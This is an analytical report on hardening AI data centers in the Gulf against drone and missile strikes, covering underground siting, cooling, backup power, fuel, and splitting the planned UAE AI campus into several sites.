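Large industrial sites may be too big to armor. Serhii Sukhomlyn, the head of Ukraine's Restoration Agency, said that protecting a large thermal power plant would take about five years and "a sarcophagus like at the Chornobyl nuclear power plant." He called the idea unrealistic. The National Research Council similarly judged that protecting federal offices against every threat would be prohibitively expensive and probably impossible.

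Sukhomlyn's answer was to protect individual parts of a plant so that it could keep running at reduced output. A building's size helps with this because, as *MIL-HDBK-1013/14* points out, a small bomb affects only a local area of a large building. If a drone destroyed everything within 10 meters, it would wreck about 314 square meters, or 3 percent of a building with a floor area of 10,000 square meters. At the same scaled distance (Z), a missile with ten times the explosive would destroy everything within about 22 meters, or about 15 percent of the building, not counting any collapse.

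This argument works only if the rest of the building can keep running. Most civilian blast standards are a poor guide here because they are written mainly to save people and allow considerable damage to the structure. The Whole Building Design Guide considers moderate damage a reasonable design goal for most new buildings but suggests a goal of minor damage for those that must stay in operation. For a data center, that means keeping fire, smoke and water out of the halls that were not hit and maintaining their power and cooling.

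Limiting the damage is the more realistic goal, and Ukraine's experience with drones supports it. Shmyhal's claim that repairs after ballistic hits take a week is more tentative, but even much slower repairs would improve on the Amazon outages, which have lasted nine months. Ukraine's repairs also depend on having parts ready, and Ukrenergo keeps spare transformers in stock.

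## Building underground and inside mountains

An underground data center has soil or rock above it instead of a heavy concrete roof. Unnamed sources say Emirati officials are considering such sites, but no Gulf government appears to have announced one. Sites in Israel, Norway and China show that companies can put servers underground, but removing the heat is harder, especially in the Gulf.

### Concrete boxes, old mines and new tunnels

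Builders make a buried concrete box by digging a pit, casting a reinforced structure inside and covering the structure with soil or another building. Oracle has one in Jerusalem for its public cloud. Its four floors lie beneath five levels of parking and a 17-story building, about 50 meters below ground, according to Data Center Dynamics. Scheer (2021) reported an estimated cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

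A company can instead move into an existing mine or military bunker. Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway has 120,000 square meters of old mine chambers, according to Business Norway. Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* describes a main level with 14 "streets" of servers leading off a 300-meter avenue.

Reusing old chambers saves most of the digging. Larry Hall, who owns the Kansas bunker company Survival Condo, told Jones that a new nuclear-hardened bunker costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as building above ground. The cheapest site his firm had priced was an existing 54,000-square-foot (5,000-square-meter) bunker at $45 million, or about $830 per square foot.

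Where there is no suitable mine, builders can bore tunnels into a hill. The Chinese technology company Tencent dug more than 30,000 square meters of tunnels inside a 100-meter-high hill in Guizhou province. Each of the five entrances is about 15 meters high, according to Deng in *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou*.

### What soil and rock stop

Soil stops fragments within a short distance, and a Shahed-136 carries too little explosive to blast a deep crater. By a common rule of thumb, a crater's width in meters is 0.8 times the cube root of the charge in kilograms. A 50-kilogram charge would therefore make a crater about 3 meters wide, and such craters are usually much shallower than they are wide. A few meters of soil over a strong concrete roof should protect a data center from one drone, and probably from several.

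A data center buried under soil needs a strong roof. Three meters of soil weigh about 5.4 tonnes per square meter, more than seven times as much as a concrete slab 30 centimeters thick, so an operator cannot simply heap soil on an existing data center. The rock above a well-placed tunnel, by contrast, mostly supports itself.

A ballistic missile is especially dangerous to an underground building because it can penetrate the ground before it explodes. The surrounding earth then confines the blast and transmits more of its energy to the building as violent shaking. Designers can lay a sacrificial concrete slab near the surface to absorb the impact and mount the servers on springs. Deep, solid rock protects much better than soil. The heaviest American bunker-busting bomb weighs 13.6 tonnes and reportedly reaches a depth of about 60 meters, and Iran is not known to have anything comparable.

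Depth figures can be misleading, however. Tencent's tunnels can have at most about 85 meters of rock above them, and much less near the entrances. In Jerusalem, part of the 50 meters is parking levels, which are mostly air, although each floor slab may help stop a weapon. Oracle's manager in Israel told Scheer that the services would keep running after a direct missile hit, but he was describing his own company's product and did not name a type of missile.

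### Existing sites and a gigawatt campus

The existing sites are far smaller than the campuses planned for the Gulf.

| Site | Type | Size | Cover | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, Jerusalem | Buried concrete box | 14,000 square meters | About 50 m below ground | Public cloud for Israeli customers |
| Techtonic, Bet Shemesh, Israel | Underground server hall, due to open in 2025 | 16 MW | Should survive a direct missile attack, according to the company | Server hosting |
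| Lefdal, Norway | Reused mine | 80 MW | Mountain rock | Commercial customers and a national supercomputer |
| Tencent, Guizhou | New tunnels | About 50,000 servers | Hill 100 m high | Tencent's most important data |

The figures for Techtonic come from another Data Center Dynamics article, and those for Lefdal's power supply from Datacenter Forum. Lefdal planned to add another 80 megawatts within two to three years. But the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE would need 12 or 13 times as much power as Lefdal's present site, and the full 5-gigawatt campus about 62 times as much.

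Tencent put only about 6 percent of its 470,000-square-meter site underground, in tunnels. China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) gives the site's capacity as 300,000 servers, with one-sixth of them in the tunnels. Those 50,000 servers would need about 25 megawatts if each used 500 watts, which is an assumption.

Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the hyperscalers' facilities are so large that burying them would be costly. Cost is less of an obstacle for AI chips because each rack holds so much computing. At 100 kilowatts per rack, 200 megawatts of servers fill 2,000 racks. If each rack and its share of the aisles takes up 5 square meters, the servers need about 10,000 square meters, a third of the area of Tencent's tunnels.

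Jones estimated that an underground concrete shelter the size of a Manhattan city block might cost $200 million, not including power, cooling and servers. At Hall's price, $200 million would buy about 9,300 square meters, nearly enough for those racks. Stargate UAE's $30 billion budget works out to $6 billion per 200 megawatts, so the shelter would add about 3 percent to the cost. The true figure would be higher because electrical and cooling equipment also takes up space. Hall also warned that building in the Middle East can cost more, depending on the terrain.

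### Getting rid of 200 megawatts

Putting servers closer together saves floor space but does not reduce the heat they produce, so a 200-megawatt site still has to release about 200 megawatts of heat continuously.

Suppose the site removes all of it by evaporating water. At warm outdoor temperatures, each kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules as it evaporates. A megawatt is a megajoule per second, so the site needs

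200 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 83 kilograms of water per second.

That comes to about 7,200 tonnes a day, or nearly three Olympic swimming pools. The full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would need 36,000 tonnes a day. Real cooling towers use more, often by about a third, because operators have to flush out the salts that evaporation leaves behind. Evaporative cooling depends on a reliable water supply, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright points out. The UAE gets much of its fresh water from desalination plants, so a buried data center would still depend on large plants on the surface.

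Dry cooling uses no water, but the coolers have to stand in the open because they need so much air. Fans blow outside air over coils filled with warm liquid, and the air carries the heat away. If the air warms by 10°C as it passes, removing 200 megawatts takes about 18,000 cubic meters of air per second. At a brisk 10 meters per second, that much air needs 1,800 square meters of openings, or eight tunnel mouths 15 meters high and 15 meters wide. The hot air needs at least as many to get out.

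They also work worst when the Gulf is hottest. Air at 45°C cannot cool a liquid below 45°C, and in practice the liquid stays several degrees warmer. Some of the newest AI servers can use cooling water at 45°C, so they might need mechanical chillers only on the hottest days. Ordinary server halls need air below about 27°C and would need chillers all summer. A chiller that removes three units of heat for each unit of electricity would use another 67 megawatts, so the site would have to release 267 megawatts of heat instead of 200.

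Guizhou is much cooler than the Gulf, and Tencent expected outside air to cool its tunnels there for 70 percent of the year, according to Data Center Dynamics. Lefdal passes cold fjord water through 12 heat exchangers with a total capacity of 90 megawatts, according to BeBeez. DLA Piper (2026) describes a former military site inside a mountain that also uses seawater, and where the cold rock reduces the need for active cooling. Rock in the UAE would help much less, since underground temperatures there are probably close to 30°C. Rock also conducts heat too slowly to absorb 200 megawatts for long.

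| Way to remove 200 MW | What has to flow in | Main difficulty in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporation | 83 kg of water and roughly 4,000 cubic meters of air per second | Fresh water supply and humid coastal air |
| Dry cooling | 18,000 cubic meters of air per second | Summer temperatures and huge openings |
| Seawater, warming by 10°C | 5 cubic meters of water per second | Warm sea and a pumping station on the shore |

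Seawater is the easiest of the three to bring underground, because 5 cubic meters per second fits through a pipe less than 2 meters wide. Surface water in the Gulf can reach about 35°C in summer, which is too warm to cool ordinary server halls without chillers but cool enough for the newest AI servers. The site would have to be near the coast, and the intake would need protection too.

### Power lines, air and doors

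An underground data center still needs electricity from outside. When Lefdal expanded its supply from 20 to 80 megawatts, it put the transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain to keep out intruders and drones, according to Datacenter Forum. The last stretch of cable can also run underground. But Lefdal depends on the regional 132-kilovolt network, and a Gulf site would depend on power stations and lines that no data center operator can bury.

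Designers can fit the air and exhaust ducts with blast valves, which snap shut when a pressure wave arrives. They can also bend the entrance tunnels so that a blast does not travel straight to the servers, and fit the tunnels with heavy doors. Tencent planned a large metal gate at each of its five entrances.

An attack on the surface equipment could therefore shut down an underground data center for weeks while leaving its servers intact. That would still be much better than what happened in the UAE's zone 2, where Amazon's customers permanently lost data. Burial protects stored data better than it protects continuous service, which may be why Tencent reserved its tunnels for its most important data.

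### Ground conditions, maintenance and escape

Much of Abu Dhabi's coast is flat, with salty groundwater close to the surface. The water pushes up on anything buried in it. A box that extends 10 meters below the water level must resist an upward force of about 10 tonnes per square meter, nearly twice the weight of three meters of soil. The salt also corrodes steel reinforcement, so the concrete needs good waterproofing.

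The mountains of the northern UAE are drier, but their rock varies. Those in Ras Al Khaimah are largely limestone, which can contain caves and channels that carry water. Much of Fujairah's rock is hard, but some of it has altered into a weaker, slippery mineral called serpentine. Engineers would have to drill test holes before choosing a site. They already have some experience in Fujairah, since Abu Dhabi's national oil company hired a South Korean contractor in 2019 to dig caverns there for 42 million barrels of crude oil. Tunnel entrances also need to be above the dry valleys, which can flood suddenly after rain.

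Hall told Jones that building underground makes expansion and maintenance harder. Oracle cannot add a floor above its Jerusalem site because a parking garage is there. A tunnel operator can dig another hall, but may have to stop blasting whenever the vibration could disturb running servers. Lefdal is easier to expand because its chambers already exist.

Tunnels and doors have to be big enough for heavy equipment, because operators replace servers every few years and a large transformer can weigh over 100 tonnes. Tencent planned to install its servers in factory-built modules similar to shipping containers. Pipes and cables also need room around them for repairs.

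Fire is more dangerous underground because smoke has few ways out. Staff need at least two exits far enough apart that one fire or explosion cannot block both, though each exit is another opening to protect. They may also need a sealed refuge with its own air. Gas used to put out fires can also suffocate anyone still in the room. Having fewer people inside reduces the danger. Tencent's caves need no staff for daily operation, according to SHINE's *Tencent opens big data center in Guizhou*, though repair crews still have to go in.

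### More than three years

Hall estimated that an underground data center takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. An underground site started in January 2027 would therefore open in 2030 at the earliest. By then a company building above ground could have finished one data center and perhaps started using a second.

This estimate comes from one man who sells bunkers, and most of his clients want facilities smaller than an average data center. It covers only construction, so surveys and design could add time. A 200-megawatt site in the Gulf could take much longer, particularly if engineers find bad rock, though crews might speed up the work by digging several tunnels at once.

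### What the UAE is considering

A Reuters report on splitting up the UAE-US AI Campus, carried by The Straits Times on September 11, cited four unnamed sources for the idea of building some of the data centers underground. Only two sources, one of them an industry executive, described the proposal to put the most sensitive data inside mountains.

Reuters noted that the UAE is mostly flat but has mountains in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. It did not report that officials had chosen either emirate, and no tunnel site is publicly known. Reuters also could not determine how close officials were to a new plan, or how the changes would affect cost and timing.

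Building in the northern mountains would shorten the warning time before an attack. Ras Al Khaimah is about 100 kilometers from Iranian territory, less than half the distance from Iran to the city of Abu Dhabi. This hardly matters for data deep inside a mountain, but air defenses would have less time to protect the power lines and cooling equipment outside. Fujairah has a coast on the Gulf of Oman, so a site there could use seawater.

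A few days after the Reuters report, the Wall Street Journal reported that Emirati officials had raised the idea of underground data centers. According to a summary by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, the newspaper cited informed sources and said building underground would add to already enormous construction costs. The second report makes it more likely that the discussions are real, although both newsrooms may have spoken to some of the same people. Stan (2026) relied on Reuters for *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* and had not confirmed the plan independently.

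In *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, Warner (2026) reported that parts of Dubai's planned new airport might also go underground, citing a Financial Times interview with the head of Dubai Airports. TRENDS Research & Advisory, an Abu Dhabi think tank, has predicted a shift to "digital bunkers" built underground or in reinforced concrete, but this is not government policy.

Work on the campus's first phase has continued. Khazna, the campus's G42-backed developer, said it was on track to deliver the first 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. It is too late to put that part underground. In late October, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) still described the project as a single planned campus that could eventually use as much power as a quarter of current Emirati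 demand. As of early December 2026, neither G42 nor the Emirati government had publicly confirmed an underground or mountain data center.

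## Backup power and cooling

Even servers deep inside a mountain stop working if they lose electricity or cooling. Amazon's Bahrain site lost power in March after a drone came down nearby without hitting the building. Large data centers have batteries and generators, but engineers size them for a grid failure lasting hours or a few days and assume that the roads will be open and the equipment in the yard intact.

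### The first minute

Batteries power the servers until the diesel generators take over, usually within about a minute. Cooling is less well protected. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a 2025 call for research from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, notes that chillers and pumps usually have no battery backup. Without it, the servers keep producing heat during that minute while nothing carries it away.

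How long servers can run without cooling depends on how much heat the surrounding air, liquid and metal can absorb. Air-cooled halls have typically had at least one minute, and often several, before the servers had to slow down, according to ASHRAE. AI halls have less time because their racks use much more power, over 135 kilowatts each in the densest halls, according to the chipmaker NVIDIA. Pumps push liquid through metal plates on top of the chips, and each plate holds very little liquid to absorb heat.

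The best measurements come from a 2017 experiment at Binghamton University in New York, described in *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*. Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia switched off both pumps in a rack of 14 liquid-cooled servers and timed how long the processors took to start throttling, which means running more slowly to produce less heat. At full load with coolant at 45°C, the most powerful model throttled after 23 seconds. Starting with coolant at 20°C added only 11 seconds. The workload mattered more, since idle processors lasted at least five minutes without throttling.

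| Cooling failure | Time available | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid-cooled processors at full load | 23–34 seconds | Experiment, Alkharabsheh and colleagues |
| The same processors at quarter load | 56–82 seconds | Experiment, Alkharabsheh and colleagues |
| Air-cooled halls in general | At least 1 minute, often several | ASHRAE |

Those processors used at most 160 watts each, and a modern AI chip can use 1,000 or more. If the metal plate absorbed the same amount of heat, the 23 seconds would shrink to about four. This is a crude estimate, and ASHRAE found no published data on how fast the coolant may safely warm in dense liquid-cooled systems. Vertiv, which makes data center power and cooling equipment, says a high-power chip reaches its limit in under a second. Vertiv has an interest in making the danger sound urgent, but an operator of a dense AI hall should plan for seconds rather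 than minutes.

Throttling protects the chips and doesn't erase stored data, but it only delays a shutdown if the cooling stays off.

### Restarting the chillers

Chillers can take much longer to restart than generators. In *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, Lin, Zhang and VanGilder modeled an air-cooled hall with 400 kilowatts of servers. The generator powered the fans and pumps after one minute, but the chiller needed 12 minutes to restart, and the room stayed too hot until about 17 minutes after the power failed. The racks averaged only 4 kilowatts each, far less than in a modern AI hall, which would heat up much faster.

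A long delay can also stop the chillers from recovering. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) describes cases in Sydney where the returning water had become so hot that pressure in the restarted chillers rose too high, and they shut down again within minutes.

Operators can put the pumps on batteries and keep a tank of chilled water ready. Wild's engineering firm, Cundall, simulated a total loss of grid power. Without either measure, temperatures passed recommended limits within seconds in one case. Battery power for the pumps and fans delayed the rise, but the tank helped most. In the liquid-cooled system Cundall modeled, the tank kept the water supply within limits for the whole outage. Cundall sells this kind of analysis, but its model's temperatures were within 0.2°C of those measured in a live test.

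Suppose a 100-megawatt site needs to cover ten minutes and the water can warm by 10°C. Each cubic meter then absorbs about 42 megajoules, so the tank must hold

100 megajoules per second × 600 seconds ÷ 42 ≈ 1,400 cubic meters.

That is a little over half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. An existing site with enough space could add such a tank. The tank only covers the time until the chillers restart. If an explosion has wrecked the chillers, each further hour of cooling takes another 8,600 cubic meters, and repairs can take weeks or months.

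### Spare units and separate yards

Engineers call the number of machines a site needs N. An N+1 design has one spare, and a 2N design has a complete second set. A 20-megawatt data center needs eight 2.5-megawatt generators, so N+1 means nine generators and 2N means 16. A cooling rack that the Taiwanese server maker QCT sells for NVIDIA's AI systems uses N+1 for its pumps, with three where two are enough, and 2N for its power supplies, with six where three are enough (QCT, 2025).

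One spare generator protects very well against ordinary breakdowns. If each generator has a 1 percent chance of failing to start, a site that needs eight and has exactly eight has about an 8 percent chance of falling short. With a ninth, the site falls short only if at least two fail, and the chance drops to about 0.3 percent.

This calculation assumes that the generators fail independently, but an explosion can disable several neighbors at once. If it knocks out five adjacent generators, the N+1 site has four left and can carry half its load. The 2N site still has 11, more than the eight it needs. But if all 16 share a yard, burning fuel or damage to a common switchboard may stop the rest.

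Physical separation means putting each complete set in its own yard, on different sides of the building, with its own fuel tank, switchgear and cable route. An explosion in one yard should then leave the other working. In the earlier example of 20 drones, each with a 95 percent chance of being stopped, a single yard had a 64 percent chance of taking at least one hit. If the same 20 drones split evenly between two yards, the chance that both yards are hit is about 16 percent. A failure of the area's air defenses would expose both yards, so the real benefit could be smaller.

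Separating the yards also fails if both depend on one control room or one set of cooling pipes, so chillers and pumps need the same separation as generators. Installing the ninth generator would add an assumed $1.5 million. A full second set would add $12 million at the same unit price, or 5 percent of the data center's $240 million construction cost. Separate cooling plants, extra land and longer cables would add more.

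Heat waves reduce the capacity of outdoor cooling equipment, according to the Uptime Institute, a data center research and certification body. A Gulf site with one spare chiller in January may therefore need all its chillers in August.

### Fuel for a day

A 100-megawatt data center uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. Diesel generators burn about 0.25 liters per kilowatt-hour, so running them for a day takes about 600,000 liters, or about 17 tanker trucks carrying 35,000 liters each. At an assumed price of $1 a liter, the fuel costs about $600,000 a day.

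| Load | Fuel for 1 day | Fuel for 3 days | Fuel for 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 120,000 liters | 360,000 liters | 1.2 million liters |
| 100 MW | 600,000 liters | 1.8 million liters | 6 million liters |
| 1 GW (all of Stargate UAE) | 6 million liters | 18 million liters | 60 million liters |

Data centers commonly store enough diesel to run their backup generators for one to three days and rely on deliveries after that. Larger tanks let the generators run longer, but an attack could then ignite more fuel, so operators may need several smaller tanks, buried or spaced well apart. Diesel deteriorates in storage, especially in heat, and needs regular testing and filtering.

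The Gulf refines much of its own fuel, which should make resupply easier than in most war zones, but Egypt Independent reported that Iran heavily targeted its neighbors' refineries. In a long blackout, hospitals and water plants would need the same fuel trucks and probably get them first. A gigawatt campus would need about 170 fuel deliveries a day, which seems impractical during an air raid.

The generators themselves can also fail. When Hurricane Sandy blacked out Lower Manhattan in October 2012, the data center operator Zayo stayed online for three days before its generators began to falter, according to ACHR News (2013). To avoid losing the whole site, the staff shut down part of the cooling, and the data center overheated.

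Operators can make fuel last longer by turning off less urgent work, and halving the load roughly doubles how long it lasts. A bank has to keep processing payments, but a company training an AI model can save its progress and pause for a week, so an AI campus may need full backup for only some of its halls.

### Gas and solar power on site

A data center with its own gas turbines depends on a gas pipeline rather than on distant power stations and transmission lines, because storing several days' worth of gas on site is difficult. Turbines that can switch to diesel reduce that dependence, but the diesel has to be delivered. Gas turbines also stand in yards, where they are as exposed as diesel generators.

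Solar panels need no fuel deliveries, but they need very large batteries to supply power at night. In January 2025 the Emirati energy company Masdar and the state utility EWEC announced a project in Abu Dhabi that combines 5.2 gigawatts of panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply a steady 1 gigawatt. It will cost about $6 billion. A version scaled down for a 100-megawatt data center would need 520 megawatts of panels on about 9 square kilometers and cost roughly $600 million. The data center itself, without its chips, would cost about $1.2 billion to build at the JLL price.

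One drone could destroy only a small part of a solar field this large. The batteries and the equipment that connects them to the site are more concentrated, so they would need to be spread out too. The Abu Dhabi project predates the war and will feed the public grid, so it was not designed to protect any particular data center.

### Substations, gas, water and fiber

Losing the nearest substation can black out a data center while the rest of the country has power. A campus connected to two substations is safer, provided the lines do not run side by side.

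Manufacturers build large high-voltage transformers to order, and before the war buyers commonly waited two to four years for one. No affordable diesel reserve lasts that long, so a campus that loses all its main transformers would have to find spares or a temporary connection. Shelters make that loss less likely, and a spare stored well away from the substation could cut the outage to weeks if it has the right voltage and the roads can carry it.

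On July 17, 2026, after the United States had attacked power infrastructure in Iran, an Iranian strike on a power and desalination plant in Kuwait started a fire and damaged many generating units (Hammerschlag, *Iranian strike damages a Kuwait desalination plant*, 2026). Kuwait's electricity ministry asked people to ration power (Naharnet, *Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar report Iranian attacks including on infrastructure*, 2026). By July 20, Iran had hit Kuwaiti power and water plants four days in a row, and residents were using their air conditioners less.

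Kuwait's electricity minister said the grid nevertheless held through the attacks and record summer heat, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait's grid holds despite Iran attacks, record summer heat* (2026). The minister had reason to present the summer as a success, but a national blackout in that heat would have been hard to conceal. Kuwait's experience suggests that a Gulf grid can lose many generating units without collapsing if customers cut their demand. A large data center could easily be told to cut its own.

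Gas is another shared weakness. The UAE generates most of its electricity from gas and about a quarter from its nuclear plant. Some of the gas comes by pipeline from Qatar, and ACLED's list of Iranian targets in the UAE includes a gas complex.

Water and power often fail together in the Gulf because the same plants produce both. Desalination supplies about 90 percent of Kuwait's drinking water, 86 percent of Oman's and 70 percent of Saudi Arabia's, according to Hammerschlag. A 100-megawatt data center that cools entirely by evaporation uses about 3,600 cubic meters of water a day, six times the volume of diesel its generators would burn. Three days of storage would fill more than four Olympic pools. Dry coolers don't need this water, but they use more electricity and so more diesel during a blackout.

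A data center also needs fiber connections, since customers cannot reach its servers without a network. Operators usually bring in at least two cables by different routes, but the routes may meet at a coastal landing station or pass through the same narrow sea. Cuts to several Red Sea cables in September 2025 slowed traffic on Microsoft's cloud, although its data centers were undamaged. Iran's threats in October 2026 also covered cables.

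### Blackouts in Ukraine

Ukraine has far more experience of attacks on its grid than any Gulf state. Russia used about 12,800 missiles and drones in mass strikes in 2025 and early 2026, compared with about 2,800 from 2022 to 2024, according to the Ukrainian energy think tank DiXi Group. In January and February 2026, grid operators imposed emergency blackouts lasting more than eight hours, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine endures harshest winter of war as energy grid holds*. By the end of that winter, the country had a power shortfall of 5 to 6 gigawatts, Kyiv Post's *Let There Be Light* reported. That is about as much as the entire UAE-US AI Campus would use.

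Businesses got through the blackouts largely on generators. This cost them 15 to 20 percent more than grid power, the Associated Press reported in Newsday. A 2-megawatt data center needs 4,000 liters of diesel, a fraction of one truckload, to run through an eight-hour blackout, while a 100-megawatt data center needs 200,000 liters.

There is little public evidence on how Ukrainian data centers fared. Ali, a columnist for the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, writes that the grid attacks caused widespread data center outages, but doesn't say how many sites failed or for how long. According to Ali, Ukraine had moved more than 10 petabytes of important data to foreign clouds by mid-2022. Its digital services therefore survived partly because they no longer depended on Ukrainian power. Generators alone might not have been enough, and a Gulf AI campus would be much harder to run on diesel than anything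 Ukraine had to keep running.

### What Gulf operators plan

The only specific report of new backup equipment in the Gulf concerns the UAE-US AI Campus. According to The Straits Times, one unnamed source told Reuters that the redesign would likely include more backup power and cooling systems. G42 has not confirmed this. Hancock (2026) suggested in *From missiles to malware* that Gulf governments might build more redundancy into their networks, but this was a prediction, not an announced policy.

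As of early December 2026, no Gulf operator had publicly announced that it had installed extra generators, fuel tanks or chillers because of the strikes, though some may have done so quietly. This equipment is easier than a heavy roof to add to a finished site, so it could still be added even to the campus's first 200 megawatts. Reuters' source did not say how much backup the designers had in mind, or whether they would put it all in one yard.

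## Splitting one large campus into several sites

Separate generator yards can keep a data center running after one explosion, but they don't help if a fire leads the authorities to shut down the whole site, as happened to Amazon in the UAE. The UAE is reportedly considering whether to split its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus among several sites around the country.

### What Reuters reported

The project began as a single campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest AI deployment outside the United States. Reuters reported on September 11, 2026, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that a review of the single-campus plan began soon after Iran started attacking its Gulf neighbors. Its six anonymous sources included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives.

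Only some of the six described each change.

| Reported change | Sources | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| A network of data centers across the UAE instead of one 26-square-kilometer campus | Four | Likely |
| Some data centers underground | Four | Under consideration |
| Interceptors and jamming equipment | Three | Part of the redesign |
| First phase stays where it is, with protection against air attack | Two | Expected |
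| The most sensitive data inside mountains | Two | Under consideration |
| Blast-resistant concrete, more backup power and cooling | One | Likely |

The basic claim is fairly credible because officials from two governments and industry executives are unlikely to share a motive for leaking it. The details are much less certain, since Reuters could not establish the timing or cost of a final plan and did not say how many new sites there would be or how large.

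G42 neither confirmed nor denied the split, replying that work was going as planned and that the details were under review. OpenAI, which is due to use the first phase, said it was making "good progress" with the UAE. The Emirati technology ministry, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not respond to Reuters, and the Japanese investor SoftBank declined to comment.

A campus is much easier to divide before it has tenants or buildings. Builders are already working on the first phase, near Al Dhafra Air Base, but the other 4 gigawatts were still available in October 2025, when Al Kaissi of G42 said the company was in "deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*.

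### Progress since September

As of early December 2026, neither G42 nor the Emirati government had publicly confirmed that the campus would be split. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described a single 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, as did Zanon a day later. Both may simply have repeated the announced plan, so they are weak evidence against a redesign.

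The research group Epoch AI tracks the construction in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. The November 18 update lists no capacity in operation. Epoch AI expected two buildings of 100 megawatts each to start running in December. Eight more such buildings would complete the first gigawatt, probably around January 2028. The latest satellite image dates from November 2025, before the war, so it can't show whether builders have changed the layout since.

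The UAE was already building large AI data centers in more than one place before the strikes. MEED's *Khazna expects to build more 100MW-scale data centres* (2024) describes a 100-megawatt data center under construction in the emirate of Ajman. Epoch AI says the Ajman project is more than a year late and also due in December 2026. Because construction began before the strikes, its opening would not be evidence that the government had adopted the reported redesign.

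### One site or ten

Splitting a 5-gigawatt campus into ten equal sites means that an attack that stops one site removes a tenth of the capacity instead of all of it.

Splitting the campus does not reduce the capacity lost when a drone disables a single building. At 100 megawatts per building, the full campus would have about 50 buildings, so losing one would remove about 2 percent of the capacity wherever the others were. Dispersal helps against events that shut down a whole site, such as the loss of a main substation, a cut in the cooling water, or an unexploded warhead that forces an evacuation.

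Take the earlier raid of 20 drones, each with a 5 percent chance of getting through, and suppose that one hit is enough to stop a site. Against a single campus, the attacker has a 64 percent chance of stopping all 5 gigawatts, so the average loss is 3.2 gigawatts. If the same drones split evenly among ten sites, each site faces two of them, and its risk is

1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.098, or about 10 percent.

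The average loss falls to about 0.5 gigawatts. The chance that at least one of the ten sites stops is still 64 percent, but the chance that all of them stop is practically zero.

The attacker would need 200 drones to threaten all ten sites as seriously as the single campus. At the usual estimates, these would cost $4 million to $10 million. Iran fired 541 drones at the UAE in the first two days of the war. Dispersal therefore makes a complete shutdown ten times as expensive, but Iran could still afford it.

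The calculation also assumes that the sites fail only one at a time. Ten sites that depend on the same gas supply or the same few power stations could lose grid power together, and would then run only until their diesel ran out.

### When dispersal weakens the defense

Splitting a fixed number of air-defense weapons among more sites can increase losses. Suppose the UAE has ten gun systems for the project, and each can stop at most two drones in a raid. As before, assume one hit shuts down a site. The attacker also knows where the guns are.

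| Drones in the raid | Loss with one site and ten gun systems | Loss with ten sites and one gun system each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 0.5 GW |
| 18 | None | 3 GW |
| 21 | 5 GW | 3.5 GW |
| 30 | 5 GW | 5 GW |

Three drones can shut down a small site, because its one gun system can stop only two. Ten gun systems at a single campus stop every raid of up to 20 drones, but a larger raid shuts down the whole campus. Dispersal therefore reduces the loss only in raids of 21 to 29 drones, and from 30 upward the layout makes no difference. If each of the ten small sites had ten gun systems, an attacker would need 210 drones to shut them all down, but the UAE would have to buy 100 systems.

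Real defenses miss some drones and stop more than two, so the thresholds are only illustrative. But splitting a campus without adding air defenses makes small raids more likely to succeed. Dispersal works well when each site has a useful defense, or when the attacker can send enough weapons to overwhelm even a concentrated defense.

A very large campus is also hard to guard, even though it has only one fence. If the 26 square kilometers form a square, its corners are 3.6 kilometers from the center. A gun at the center with a range of 4 kilometers barely covers them, so the campus needs several guns around its edge even if it isn't split. At a site with a tenth of the area, the same gun reaches almost 3 kilometers past the corners. However, ten square sites need about 64 kilometers of fence in total, compared with 20 for the single campus.

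Several sites within a few tens of kilometers of one another could share a Patriot battery for defense against ballistic missiles. Sites scattered across the country would need more batteries or would have to be built near cities that existing batteries already protect, where falling debris is more dangerous.

Fences and gatehouses for ten sites would cost $50 million to $200 million, at Collin Sloan's figure of $5 million to $20 million per facility. That is small compared with the roughly $60 billion it would cost to build 5 gigawatts of data centers at the JLL price, excluding chips. Grid connections are a bigger problem. If each main transformer carries 250 megawatts and every site keeps one spare, a single campus needs 21 transformers and ten sites need 30. Each transformer can take years to arrive. No one has published an estimate of the overall cost of dividing the UAE campus.

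Splitting the campus could make the grid more stable. Zanon estimates that the full campus could use up to a quarter as much power as the Emirates do now, which would be up to a fifth of the new total. If it suddenly disconnected, power stations would have to cut their output within seconds to avoid tripping. A 500-megawatt site would account for only about 2 percent of the total.

### Answering questions and training models

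How easily a campus can be split also depends on what its chips do. Answering users' questions is easy to divide among sites because each site can keep its own copy of the AI model, and the network can send a question to whichever site has room. At 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber, sending a question 300 kilometers and returning the answer adds 3 milliseconds to a response that may take several seconds to produce. If one of ten sites stops, the other nine can take over its users, provided all ten normally run at 90 percent of capacity or less.

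Much of the work announced for the campus is of this type. Oracle chairman Larry Ellison said the first phase would have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. EconoTimes reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export.

Training is much harder to divide. It adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, over many thousands of steps, and the chips have to exchange results at every step. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers spread it over many chips that work in sync. According to *Agora* (2026), connections carry hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a server and tens between servers.

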